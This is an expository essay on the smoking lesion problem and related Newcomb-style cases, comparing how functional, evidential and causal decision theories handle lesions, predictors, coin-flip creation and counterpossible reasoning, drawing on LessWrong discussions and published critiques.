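Demski called Treutlein's version an excellent example, and looked for a rule that would use the evidence an act provides without treating the act as a way to change one's type. He first tried choosing the act with the greatest "gain". To find an act's gain, the robot supposes that it has chosen the act, updates its beliefs accordingly, and calculates how much worse off it would be if it switched. With Demski's payoffs, a smoke-lover's gain is +10 for smoking and −10 for refraining, so it smokes.

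Treutlein showed that the rule fails with his own payoffs. The gain from smoking is 10. The gain from refraining is 90 − 100 × P, where P is the probability that a refraining robot is a smoke-lover. Since half the robots are smoke-lovers and only they have a reason to smoke, P is at most 0.5. The gain from refraining is therefore at least 40, so the smoke-lover wrongly refrains. Demski conceded that the rule fails in this case.

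He then proposed a rule that he later recognised as Jeffrey's ratification test, using CDT's standard to compare the acts. With Demski's payoffs, smoking is the only act that passes for a smoke-lover. With Treutlein's, both acts pass, so the test allows smoking, the right answer, but does not select it. Smoking passes because a robot that knows it will smoke also knows that the hunter is coming. Refraining passes because a robot that knows it will refrain has at least a 50% chance of being the other type, which makes switching to smoking seem too dangerous.

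Attempts to find a less artificial case of self-ignorance had mixed results. One commenter described an agent deciding whether to attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. Her chance of success is 50%, but she can give up 10 to do a calculation that will move it to 1% or 99%. The commenter argued that an EDT agent would usually do the calculation but would sometimes attempt the mission without it, because attempting the mission would be evidence that she had done the calculation and got 99%. Demski replied that the agent knows she hasn't done the calculation.

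Demski gave a better example, in which an absent-minded football fan can never remember which team she supports. She loves having her team's merchandise and hates having any other team's, and she knows that whatever she buys on impulse is almost always her team's. Faced with a shelf of mugs, a CDT fan buys nothing because each mug, considered separately, is probably another team's, while an EDT fan buys the one she reaches for.

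Demski finally considered EDT agents that know their own policy, apart from random slips. Such an agent's action gives it no further evidence about its type, so it agrees with a CDT agent that has the same self-knowledge, unless a predictor can foresee even the slips. He called this a very strong version of the tickle defence. It works on the robots because a robot that knows it has settled on smoking can infer that it is a smoke-lover, which Demski had designed it not to know.

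## What if the lesion changes the decision algorithm itself?

Demski's robots differ only in what they want, and Yudkowsky and Soares likewise specify that the lesion makes people love smoking. Other versions are vaguer. Ahmed's version, which Neal quotes, has a lesion that "tends to cause both smoking and cancer" but doesn't specify how it causes smoking. An FDT agent needs to know how, because she has to judge whether her chance of cancer would change if her decision function returned a different output.

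The lesion might change people's desires, override the body so that they smoke whatever their decision function returns, or determine which decision rule they run. Or some process might predict each person's choice and give the lesion to those who will smoke, much as Newcomb's predictor fills the boxes. The table gives an FDT agent's totals in each case, using the values and cancer rates from Yudkowsky and Soares. She gives herself a 50% chance of having the lesion unless a prediction determines who gets it.

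| What links smoking and cancer | Smoke | Refrain | FDT agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lesion changes desires | $500,500 | $500,000 | Smoke |
| The lesion overrides the body | $501,000 | $500,450 | Smoke |
| The lesion builds a particular decision rule | $500,500 | $500,000 | Smoke |
| A process predicts her choice and gives smokers the lesion | $11,000 | $990,000 | Refrain |

Yudkowsky and Soares work out the case where the lesion affects desires. The hardest case is a lesion that builds a decision rule, because describing it slightly differently seems to turn it into a prediction.

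### Overrides and predictions

Suppose the lesion leaves people's desires alone but makes 90% of carriers smoke regardless of what they decide. Everyone enjoys smoking and everyone runs the same decision function. If the function returns "smoke", everyone smokes, and if it returns "refrain", only the 45% of the population whom the lesion overrides smoke. Returning "smoke" therefore gives the other 55% a pleasure worth $1,000 each and changes nobody's chance of cancer, so it is worth an average of $550 more per person.

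If these agents tried to refrain, every smoker among them would have the lesion, but if they chose to smoke, smoking wouldn't indicate the lesion. The correlation between smoking and the lesion therefore depends on what their decision function returns, but the number of deaths doesn't.

A comment on Caspar Oesterheld's post *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* compares the lesion to a gene that makes some people sneeze in bright light. In the example, Omega, the usual name on LessWrong for an extremely reliable predictor, gives $1,000,000 to anyone with the gene and, separately, $1,000 to anyone who looks at a bright light without sneezing. A person who can hold back a sneeze should do so, even though sneezing would suggest that she has the gene and will get the $1,000,000. If the gene makes her sneeze regardless, asking what she should do is pointless.

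*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* describes a gene that makes smoking more addictive. Addiction falls somewhere between a desire and an override of the agent's decision. A mild addiction is one more desire for her to weigh, while a severe one may stop her from carrying out a decision to quit. She smokes in both cases, because the output of her decision function doesn't affect whether she has the gene.

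A process that predicts her choice works like the imaginary doctor who gave the lesion to children whose reasoning would end in "smoke". If the prediction is perfect, she has a 99% chance of escaping cancer if she refrains and a 1% chance if she smokes, so she refrains for the same reason that she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent would still smoke. She would refrain even if the prediction were much less accurate. If the process is right with probability a, whichever act she chooses, refraining adds a chance of survival worth (2a − 1) × $980,000, which exceeds the $1,000 pleasure of smoking once a is above about 50.05%.

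### Could a lesion promote a decision rule?

In his 1969 paper, Nozick discussed a common cause that affects how people reason about what to do. Ahmed and Eells also considered this possibility, and both dismissed it.

Ahmed (2014) considers people who have never heard that smoking is a sign of the lesion. The lesion presumably makes them smoke more too. Smoking is not bad news for them, so CDT and EDT both advise them to smoke if they like it, as does FDT. Switching such a person from one of these rules to another would not change whether she smoked, so the lesion must work in some other way. Ahmed calls it absurd to suppose that it works by promoting a decision rule.

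Neal accepts this for a world in which some people don't know about the correlation, but he describes another in which everybody does. Everyone there once believed, wrongly, that smoking and cancer were correlated without one causing the other. They all wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and others didn't. Researchers later found a real correlation, and a randomized trial showed that smoking wasn't the cause. Interviews found no difference between smokers and non-smokers in their beliefs or desires. The remaining explanation is that a lesion causes cancer and also inclines people towards a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking.

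Neal admits that the story is implausible, but thinks it is not much less plausible than the usual one. He also notes that when writing about the prisoner's dilemma, Ahmed himself grants that a common cause could affect how people deliberate.

Eells objected instead that if everyone is rational, a common cause can affect their beliefs and desires but not which decision rule they use, because rationality already settles that. Neal answers that this requires people never to make mistakes about decision theory, and that the long argument over Newcomb's problem shows that many do, whoever is right. This is a good answer, because the agent only has to think that other people, who are as sure of themselves as she is, use a different rule, even if she thinks that rule is wrong.

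Neal thinks she should still smoke. He compares her to someone who notices that good decision-makers get cancer more often than bad ones, perhaps because one gene affects both decision-making and cancer risk. It would be odd for her to expect to avoid cancer by doing something she considers irrational. If she smokes and falls ill, she can say that she had the lesion through no fault of her own. Neal is less sure that she can tell healthy non-smokers they "could have done better", since they lack the clear-headedness she thinks the lesion brings.

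Neal leaves open what an evidential theorist would reply. An FDT agent agrees with his verdict but needs a different reason for it. His argument relies on the fact that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and an FDT agent doesn't accept that kind of argument in Newcomb's problem.

### What the agent holds fixed

Suppose the lesion is tissue that grows into circuitry running FDT. People without it grow circuitry that runs a different rule, which avoids bad omens. Both groups want to smoke and know the statistics. One agent can't tell which circuitry she has, and she considers what would happen if her function returned "refrain".

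If she is a carrier, her refraining would mean that the other carriers refrain too, because they run the same function. The study that linked smoking to the lesion would then have had different findings. So she can't imagine refraining while holding fixed both the study's findings and her lesion.

Under FDT, when she considers her decision function returning something else, she should imagine that the study's findings were different but the tissue was the same. The findings depend on what the function returns, because the people in the study were running it. The tissue grew by ordinary biochemistry, and it would have grown in the same way and been just as poisonous if the rule it built had returned something else.

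If she has a 50% chance of having the lesion, smoking is worth 0.5 × $11,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,500 to her, and refraining is worth $500,000. The totals are the same for a lesion that changes desires. In both cases, the lesion determines which function controls her act, and she gains only if that function is the one she is computing.

Suppose instead that we define "the lesion" by its effect, as whatever produces rules that return "smoke", and that people with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time. If her function returned "refrain", her circuitry wouldn't count as a lesion, so she would have to imagine herself without the lesion whenever she imagined refraining. Refraining would then have an expected value of $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so she would refrain.

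If changing the decision algorithm means that the circuitry no longer counts as a lesion, the verdict changes only if the circuitry also stops causing cancer. Losing the label wouldn't do that. If a town's tallest building contains asbestos, putting up a taller one doesn't remove the asbestos. For the cancer to disappear, something in the body would have to respond to the algorithm's output, and such a body would contain a predictor. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* calls it "physical nonsense" when an EDT agent imagines her genes changing to suit her act. The same criticism would apply to an FDT agent who imagined this of an ordinary gene.

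Whether the agent should hold the lesion fixed therefore depends on how the problem is worded. If the problem describes a bodily lesion that causes cancer in the usual way, she should hold it fixed, even if the lesion also produces her decision rule. If the problem guarantees that smokers will have the lesion whatever anyone's decision rule outputs, she should let the lesion vary with her decision. A problem that gives only an observed correlation, even a perfect one, supports neither conclusion, because an ordinary lesion and a hidden predictor could produce the same records.

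Yudkowsky and Soares consider a problem unfair if it punishes agents directly for their decision procedure. A lesion that makes people run FDT comes close to doing that, since everyone who runs FDT has the lesion and 99% of them die of cancer. By their standard, the death rate is not evidence that FDT is a bad rule.

### When the agent knows her own rule

An agent who knows which rule she runs may learn nothing more about the lesion from smoking. Suppose half of 2,000 people have the lesion. Of the carriers, 90% run rule A, which favours smoking, and 10% run rule B, which favours refraining. Among non-carriers, the proportions are reversed. People act against their rule 5% of the time.

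| | Smokers with the lesion | Refrainers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| People who run rule A | 855 of 950 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| People who run rule B | 5 of 50 (10%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| Everyone | 860 of 1,000 (86%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

Knowing her decision rule plays the same role for an EDT agent here as knowing about her craving does in the tickle defence. If she doesn't know her rule, she values smoking at $148,200 and refraining at $852,800, so she refrains. If she knows that she runs rule B, her chance of having the lesion is 10% whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth $893,000 and refraining $892,000, so she smokes.

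But if rule B is EDT, nearly all its followers will smoke once they know which rule they run, and the table will no longer be accurate. The statistics have to come from people who don't know their rule or don't use that knowledge. An FDT agent who knows her rule gets the same totals as the EDT agent, and she smokes whether or not other people know theirs.

A comment on Oesterheld's post describes someone who knows which decision theory she follows, and knows that a gene makes people follow it, but hasn't yet worked out what the theory recommends. She can't tell whether she has the gene that a study has linked to taking one box or the one it has linked to taking two, so reaching a conclusion still gives her evidence about her genes. The commenter leaned towards one-boxing, reasoning that she controls which kind of gene hers turns out to be. She does control how a study would classify it, but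 whether that helps her depends on what happens to the classification afterwards.

### A gene in place of a predictor

In Oesterheld's version of Newcomb's problem, a study has found that most people who take both boxes have a certain gene and that people who take one box don't. Omega reads the agent's DNA, rather than modeling her reasoning, and puts $1,000,000 in box B if she lacks the gene. Oesterheld expected most readers to take one box, and asked how the problem differs from a medical one in which they would smoke.

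Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, replied that the answer depends on how Omega chose that gene. If Omega picked a gene at random and it happened to correlate with two-boxing, updateless agents' decision doesn't affect whose boxes are full, so they should take both boxes. If Omega searched for the most common gene among two-boxers, their decision can affect which gene it finds.

Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 300 people have a gene that makes them updateless agents and another 200 have a gene that compels them to take both boxes. The other 500 take one box. If the updateless agents take both boxes, their gene is the most common one among two-boxers, so Omega leaves their boxes empty and they get $1,000 each. If they take one box, Omega finds the compulsion gene instead, and each of the 300 gets $1,000,000. Their choice changes the result of the study Omega acts on,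 but not anyone's DNA.

An FDT agent who runs the same function as the people in the study would reason the same way. She holds her genes fixed and lets the study's results vary with her decision, just as she holds fixed the lesion that builds FDT. In the smoking lesion problem, however, the lesion causes the cancer and would do so even if nobody had ever done a study.

Another comment on the post suggests that such a study serves as a simulation, but only if its subjects were in a situation like the agent's and reasoned about it as she does. If they acted on impulse, she learns little about herself from them and can take both boxes. This is right, but the money must also depend on what the study found.

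Oesterheld disputed the distinction, replying that his problem already includes the fact that Omega looks at the two-boxing gene, and that a gene that causes an illness acts just as reliably in every patient. He also suggested that, in Yudkowsky's problem about chewing gum and throat abscesses, an updateless agent could change whether agents like her carry the harmful gene by refusing gum. This confuses the gene with its correlation with behaviour. If all such agents refused gum, the gene would no longer be correlated with chewing among them, but the same agents would still carry it and be prone to abscesses.

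### Yudkowsky's chewing-gum gene

Yudkowsky calls the chewing-gum problem Solomon's Problem. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, he reports that timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, gives "the causal answer", which is to chew. That answer depends on how the gene, CGTA, makes people chew gum. Oesterheld points out that readers tend to imagine an urge that a well-informed person could easily resist. The description of the problem also allows for a gene that affects what someone thinks of CDT and EDT.

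One reader on LessWrong suspected that Yudkowsky's theory, applied consistently, would imply not smoking. The reader argued that Omega bases its prediction on the physical state of the agent's brain, so if imagining a different choice in Newcomb's problem means imagining a different prediction, it must also mean imagining a different brain. If the agent may do that, she may also imagine having a brain without the lesion when she decides whether to smoke.

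The mistake in the argument is the step from a different prediction to a different brain. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent imagines the same function returning a different output. Omega examines the same brain, computes the same function, and gets that output. Her earlier brain state doesn't have to change, so this reasoning doesn't justify imagining that she lacks the lesion.

The reader made a stronger case by stipulating that the lesion matches the choice to smoke however a person arrives at it. If the match would hold whatever an FDT agent's decision function returned, she refrains. A commenter on Oesterheld's post argues similarly that with a perfect correlation, taking one box "logically implies" having the one-boxing gene. But this implication comes from the description of the problem, and a perfect correlation doesn't imply that the gene would be different if the agent chose differently.

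A reply in the same discussion describes computer programs that contain a constant called TMP3. Programs in which it is true tend to take one box, programs in which it is false tend to take two, and Omega looks only at TMP3. A program could look up its own constant and still take both boxes without changing it. If Omega instead read the whole program and worked out what it would do, a program could take both boxes and find the million only if Omega made an error. An ordinary lesion is like TMP3. It may strongly affect how someone reasons, but its effect on her lungs doesn't involve working out what she will decide.

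### Choosing an agent by flipping a coin

Johannes Treutlein's *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017) tries to remove the doubt about where the correlation comes from. In the Coin Flip Creation problem, Omega flipped a coin when it created the agent. If the coin landed heads, Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box and made her someone who would take only that box in this problem. If it landed tails, Omega left the opaque box empty and made her someone who would take both boxes. It may have shaped her choice by giving her EDT or CDT, or by adding a single fixed rule to an ordinary human brain.

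Treutlein thinks she should take one box, because she will then discover that the coin landed heads. EDT recommends this. He argues that CDT and Yudkowsky's timeless theory don't, because a coin isn't a decision algorithm and how it lands doesn't depend on one.

A commenter objected that Omega must be overriding people. In the commenter's example, three gurus each raise two orphans, one heads child and one tails child, and teach them CDT, EDT or a theory like FDT. Whatever a guru teaches, one orphan will take one box and the other will take both, so one of them will do the opposite of what she intended. On this view, the successes of EDT's pupils prove nothing about EDT. Treutlein answered that Omega needn't override anyone, because it could have made the tails children so that they never find the arguments for one-boxing convincing. The coin then determines which decision rule each child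 follows, and the children act as they intend.

It is unclear what an FDT agent should do in this version. Suppose Omega has only two designs available, FDT and a contrary rule that does the opposite of FDT. If FDT returns "one-box", Omega uses FDT after heads and the contrary rule after tails. If FDT returns "two-box", Omega swaps them. FDT's output doesn't affect the coin, but it determines whether Omega creates an FDT agent after heads or after tails.

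The answer then depends on whose money she counts. If she counts the money that goes to whoever Omega creates, both outputs are worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500, and she is indifferent. If she counts only the money that goes to someone running FDT, "one-box" is worth $500,000 and "two-box" is worth $500. If she holds fixed both the result of the coin flip and the fact that Omega gave her FDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

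Commenters defended each of these conclusions. One thought that an updateless agent would take one box if she were selfish and be indifferent if she were altruistic. Another, writing about FDT, said the agent would take both boxes and attribute her small winnings to the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of the lesion suggests indifference, because their agent takes into account what happens to her regardless of which function she turns out to be running.

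In Treutlein's second version, Omega also simulates the agent's decision after creating her and fills the box according to the result. The same people take the same boxes and get the same money as before, yet he expects an updateless agent to switch to one-boxing, which he finds curious. An FDT agent would switch if she takes it as given that Omega gave her FDT, because the money now depends on what her function returns. If she instead accounts for how Omega chose the design, Treutlein is right to be puzzled, because the simulation can only confirm what the coin already determined and so makes no difference.

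He suspects that the smoking lesion would also stop being an argument against EDT if it were specified unambiguously. The coin flip doesn't establish this, because Omega picks each agent's rule based on what the rule will return. Someone who always takes one box could never face the problem after tails, and one commenter was wary of any problem that excludes some decision algorithms in this way. A lesion that grows by biochemistry isn't affected by what a rule returns, so it would still produce FDT in the same people if FDT returned "refrain".

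### When the agent is unsure of the mechanism

Yudkowsky and Soares give their agent a single dependence graph and no doubts about it. A more realistic agent might think that the cancer probably comes from an ordinary lesion, but that there is a small chance x that something has predicted her choice. She could work out the totals for each graph and average them. If there is a perfect prediction, refraining is $979,000 better. If there isn't, smoking is at most $1,000 better. She refrains when

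x × $979,000 > (1 − x) × $1,000

and so whenever x is more than about 0.1%. This is close to the smallest correlation that makes an EDT agent refrain, because the stakes are the same. The two agents differ in what the tenth of a percent measures. An EDT agent needs only a slight correlation between smoking and the lesion, which a survey could establish. An FDT agent ignores the correlation itself, however strong it is, unless it makes her suspect that the lesion depends on what her function returns.

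For an arterial lesion with a known biology, 0.1% is far too high. Such confidence would be harder to justify in another case from LessWrong, where autopsies find a small black box in every brain, apparently made by aliens, with a dial set to A or B. Everyone whose dial was set to A had smoked and died of a cancer that the box caused, while everyone whose dial was set to B had not smoked and had avoided the cancer. The aliens may have made people smoke, or they may have predicted who would smoke and set the dials to match. An FDT agent who gives the second explanation even a 1% chance should not smoke.

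## Does the verdict depend on how the problem is modelled?

Two FDT agents with the same evidence and the same values can disagree about whether to smoke if they use different dependence graphs. In the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares use, no arrow runs from the output of the agent's decision function to cancer, so she smokes. She would refrain if the graph included a strong enough arrow between them. FDT doesn't specify which graph is right, so critics object that choosing the graph already decides the verdict.

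### The missing arrow

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an agent needs a graph before she can use their formula to decide what to do, and that nobody has a general method for working out the graph from observation and experiment. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". They aren't sure that Pearl's framework, which supplies their do operator, can solve it.

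Yudkowsky and Soares use the graph in place of an operation they don't know how to define. That operation would take any mathematical statement, true or false, and update the agent's beliefs as if the statement were true.

Fisher's imaginary lottery is a way to find causes, but it doesn't provide all the information an FDT agent needs. Suppose a doctor foresaw which 1,000 of 2,000 children would one day choose to smoke, and gave the lesion to those 1,000. Years later, an experimenter draws lots so that half of each group smokes. About 500 smokers and 500 non-smokers die, as they would if the lesion were ordinary biology. The result shows that smoking doesn't cause cancer, which is all a CDT agent needs to know. An FDT agent also needs to know whether the lesion depends on what people's reasoning would conclude, and the lottery can't show this because lots, rather than people's reasoning,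 determine who smokes.

The experimenter could instead try to change people's reasoning, perhaps by offering a random half of them $5,000 to refrain from smoking. If the lesion were equally common in both groups, that would suggest it had an ordinary biological cause. But the doctor may not have foreseen the offers, and may have considered only what each child would do without one. The lesion would then be equally common in both groups even though it depended on people's reasoning.

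Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a judgement about the case rather than a method. They judge that the development of cancer doesn't involve evaluating anyone's future decisions, and almost everyone would agree. But people base that judgement on what they know about bodies, and FDT doesn't specify how an agent should reach a similar one in a less familiar case.

### Supposing something impossible

Nobody can change what a mathematical function returns, so nobody can test a dependence graph that way. An FDT agent still has to suppose such a change, and this is a counterpossible, a supposition of something impossible. Schwarz knows of no good model for such suppositions, and his worries apply directly to the smoker.

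To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. If a carrier whose function returns "smoke" supposed in this way that it returned "refrain", she could derive both that she has the lesion and that she doesn't. (Schwarz's example is a box in Newcomb's problem that contains a round square.) She would then have no definite chance of cancer to hold fixed.

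Schwarz also doubts that her probabilities would still be coherent. If she remains certain of the basic truths of arithmetic, and those entail that her function returns "smoke", she should be certain that it does. She can't also give probability 1 to it returning "refrain".

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6,288 + 1,048 isn't 7,336. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he ends up with a world that has no atoms and no value. Comparing smoking with a world like that wouldn't help an agent much in deciding whether to smoke.

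Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. FDT agents need only a small part of this skill, because they only have to ask how things would differ if one particular function had a different output. This comparison is reassuring up to a point, but an FDT agent who has finished her calculation knows which outputs are impossible, while a mathematician working on an open conjecture doesn't yet know whether it or its negation is impossible.

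Kocurek, who favours CDT himself, avoids counterpossibles for most people by letting "my decision algorithm" stand for whichever function they happen to run. He thinks counterpossibles arise only for an agent who is certain which function she runs and would stay certain whatever it returned. Such agents might include someone who learns her algorithm from years of therapy or brain scans, a theorist who is sure she would follow her favourite theory whatever it recommended, and an artificial agent that can read its own source code.

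The smoker in Yudkowsky and Soares's model isn't one of these exceptions, because she doesn't know whether she runs the carrier's function or the non-carrier's. But under Kocurek's proposal, she may smoke only if she holds the lesion fixed when she supposes that her function returns "smoke", and she still needs a graph to know that she should hold it fixed.

The same difficulty appears in an evidential version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote. An agent who followed it would treat a function's output as news. Suppose she gives herself a 20% chance of having the lesion and is nearly sure that the carrier's function returns "smoke" and the non-carrier's returns "refrain". She could condition on either of two pieces of news:

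| What she conditions on | Smoke | Refrain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output of the carrier's function | $794,200 | $794,000 | Smoke |
| The output of whichever function she runs | $11,000 | $990,000 | Refrain |

The carrier's function returns the same thing whoever runs it, so its output isn't evidence about an agent's body. But she can infer from the output of her own function which function it is, and therefore whether she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares don't develop this version because they have no definition of conditional probability that works for false mathematical statements.

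For agents who do need counterpossibles, Kocurek lists several existing accounts. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones, and others add mathematical facts to causal graphs. He prefers to treat an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. For example, one could suppose that 6,288 + 1,048 is 3,159 by letting "+" stand for some other operation. This also answers Schwarz's worry about coherence. If an agent accepts both a statement and its negation under some supposition, a theorist can interpret her "not" as having an unusual meaning and describe her with ordinary probabilities.

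Kocurek admits that his account is incomplete, because context has to determine which reinterpretations are reasonable. Some reinterpretations change the output of the smoker's function but leave the lesion unchanged, while others change both. She needs the judgement about biology to choose between them.

He also suggests that artificial agents could learn from experience which graphs work best. This might work for the lesion problem if designers assigned the graphs before any lesions formed. Suppose 1,000 agents get a graph with no arrow to cancer and smoke, while another 1,000 get a graph with the arrow and refrain. If the lesion is ordinary and half of each group has it, about 500 die in each group and the smokers are each $1,000 better off. If a doctor instead gives lesions to the agents he predicts will smoke, about 990 of the smokers die and only 10 of the refrainers. But a causal theorist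 could accept this as evidence about which graph to build into an agent and still deny that the agent should use it once she has the lesion.

### A trait in place of a predictor

MacAskill supports the objection with a case about a physical trait, S, that resembles the lesion. S tends to make people take one box in Newcomb's problem, and it also causes the opaque box to contain the money. No predictor is involved. An FDT agent holds S fixed, so she takes both boxes.

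MacAskill then adds a person who looks at S and fills the box if she sees that S will make the agent take one box. He presumes that FDT now recommends one-boxing, and finds it arbitrary that this should depend on whether S's influence passes through another agent. He also imagines two series of cases. In one, the person understands less and less of what she is doing, and in the other, S gradually becomes more like a predictor. Somewhere in each series, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

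A commenter who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* replied that adding a person needn't change anything. If S is upstream of the agent's decision, an FDT agent takes both boxes whether or not someone looks at S. This is the right answer if the onlooker only checks S against a list. If she instead works out how someone with S would reason, she computes the agent's function, and her prediction depends on its output. MacAskill's description fits both cases, so it doesn't determine which graph the agent should use.

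The same commenter said of the sudden reversal that choices often change abruptly when the reasons for them change gradually. If the price of one hotel gradually rises, at some point a traveller switches to the other. Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, added that CDT's recommendations can change abruptly too, since a small physical change can alter what causes what.

These replies show that a sudden change of choice is normal. MacAskill could answer that his complaint is about a sudden change in what counts as dependence. That complaint is much weaker if dependence comes in degrees. Suppose the opaque box is t percentage points more likely to be full if the agent's function returns "one box" than if it returns "two boxes". She should take one box when t is more than 0.1, because the better chance of $1,000,000 is then worth more than the sure $1,000. When t is exactly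 0.1, the two choices are equally good, so a small mistake about t near that point costs her almost nothing. However, nobody has shown how to measure t for something that is only partly a predictor.

In a simpler example from MacAskill, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take two, and the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. FDT recommends taking both boxes, at least on its most natural reading. MacAskill thinks this removes the motivation for the theory, because people who want to take one box don't usually care how the predictor works. Several commenters were happy to take both boxes, since an English person has no chance of getting the million either way.

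Demski was less sure that nationality is independent of the agent's reasoning. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children and it influences how they choose. If the agent is one of them, imagining a different choice for herself may mean imagining it for the other readers too. The predictor's statistics about Scots would then differ slightly, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction. An agent can't always tell from a trait's physical nature whether the things correlated with it depend on her.

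### Is the lesion a calculator?

MacAskill's most general objection is that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two machines compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same function if it marks positive numbers in that country. MacAskill thinks the answer depends entirely on how people choose to read the display.

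He adds that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm, an FDT agent who imagined choosing differently would also have to imagine the economy being different.

This charge is stronger for the lesion than for the economy. Among the FDT agents in Yudkowsky and Soares's model, every carrier smokes and no one else does. If we read the presence of the tissue as "smoke" and its absence as "refrain", the state of each agent's artery matches the answer that her decision function will give, so the lesion looks like a second calculator.

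The lesion matches her function for only one problem. If cigarettes became so expensive that they were no longer worth $1,000 to her, the carrier's function would return "refrain", but the lesion would still be there. By contrast, two calculators still agree when someone enters a new sum, and a good predictor would take the new price into account. Anyone can check this difference without first settling what an algorithm is. It rules out the lesion as a copy of her reasoning, though it doesn't settle how closely a process has to match her reasoning to count as one.

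A commenter similarly answered that the calculators differ only in their labels, and that anyone who knows the labels can translate. If an agent's simulation answers in French, she should compare "one box" with "une boîte" and ignore the difference in language. She can also ignore how much power the simulation uses, unless the problem makes that relevant.

Demski took the charge more seriously, calling it a big challenge for FDT. He agreed that a successful account shouldn't imply that most processes run most algorithms. He suggested that a dependence graph may be partly subjective, like a Bayesian's probabilities, but conceded that "greater indeterminacy is still worse".

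### Causal graphs have to come from somewhere too

CDT's verdict also depends on the causal graph. If the graph includes an arrow from smoking to cancer, a CDT agent may choose not to smoke. Fisher and his opponents disagreed about whether smoking causes cancer, which is what this arrow represents. Demski cites Yudkowsky's earlier reply that CDT, like his own theory, takes the structure of a problem as given, so the lack of a method for finding it is not a particular objection to his theory.

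The comparison is fair, but CDT is in the better position. Scientists can investigate the causal arrow with trials, and Pearl has explained how to infer causes from data. Demski doubts that causal structure is always easier to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers.

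Demski also argued that CDT needs counterpossibles, because physics is ultimately mathematics. Another commenter objected that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed. The commenter said this question has a clear answer, even though the change might break a law of nature. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

Schwarz denies that CDT requires agents to imagine anything impossible. An agent who considers refraining can imagine an ordinary situation in which her reasoning led her to refrain. She doesn't have to imagine her body refraining while her decision function returns "smoke". Some versions of CDT also work without a graph. Skyrms's version, for example, uses only a list of the possible states outside the agent's influence, though she still has to make the causal judgment that the lesion belongs on that list.

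### How much doubt would stop her smoking?

An FDT agent who averages over several graphs, as she might with the aliens' dials, will refrain if she thinks there is even about a 0.1% chance of a perfect predictor. If cancer depends less strongly on what her function returns, she needs a higher credence in that dependence to refrain. Suppose that everyone enjoys smoking and runs the same function, and that if the extra arrow exists, returning "refrain" lowers her chance of cancer by d. She refrains when her credence in the arrow, multiplied by d, is more than 0.001.

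| Reduction in her chance of cancer if the arrow exists | Credence in the arrow that makes her refrain |
|---|---|
| 98 percentage points | More than about 0.1% |
| 50 percentage points | More than 0.2% |
| 10 percentage points | More than 1% |
| 1 percentage point | More than 10% |
| 0.1 percentage points | None is high enough |

A CDT agent is just as sensitive to the possibility that smoking causes cancer. If she thought there was a 0.2% chance that smoking raises her risk by 98 percentage points, she would also refrain. She can lower that estimate by reading about a trial, whereas an FDT agent has to judge how likely it is that something about her body depends on her reasoning.

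One commenter used a mixture of this kind to answer MacAskill's complaint about jumps. If an agent is unsure whether she faces a smoking lesion or a Newcomb problem, her best choice will change suddenly at some probability. The calculation confirms this, but it assumes that each graph is either right or wrong, and MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which is right.

An arrow can also appear without a predictor. Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children, whose father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. Children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. If he supposes that FDT recommends against having children, he must also suppose that his father never had any. So he has children and is miserable.

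One could tell a similar story about the lesion. Suppose that women who smoke pass the lesion to their daughters, that nobody else does, and that smoking is harmless to the smoker herself. Each woman cares only about her own pleasure and survival. If the agent's mother ran the same function on the same problem, imagining "refrain" means imagining that her mother refrained and that she was born without the lesion. Refraining is then worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so she refrains, even though her mother chose long ago. A causal theorist will find this as absurd as Schwarz finds the reluctant parent. An FDT agent will reply that families who reason this way don't get the lesion. In either case, to draw her graph, the agent has to know where the lesion came from as well as how it causes cancer.

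### Can a mathematical function have an urge?

Another comment on MacAskill's critique questions whether one can ask what FDT would do with an urge to smoke. The commenter thinks that applying everyday notions like dispositions and urges directly to a mathematical theory is "a sort of type error". (In programming, a type error occurs when someone gives an operation the wrong kind of data, such as a word where it needs a number.) On this view, a procedure with a disposition to smoke is a different procedure from FDT, and one would have to define it before asking what it recommends.

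The commenter complains that philosophers talk about "the tickle defence" or "CDT" as if each were a single idea with several aspects, when the different formal versions are different theories. The commenter still thinks a theory for agents who are unsure of their dispositions would be useful, because people are often unsure of their own minds.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the error by modelling the urge as a utility function, which is a proper input to FDT. Other ways of modelling it, such as an urge that overrides the body, would need a different graph. FDT would still advise someone who enjoys smoking to smoke, unless the model made the lesion depend on her reasoning.

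### Choosing a theory by its verdicts

If a theorist has to use judgement to draw the graph, she may be tempted to draw whichever one gives the answer she already wanted. Demski says he is happy to treat awkward cases as extra requirements for a future account of counterpossibles. This is a normal way to develop a theory, but it means that the right verdicts in those cases can't count as independent support for the finished theory.

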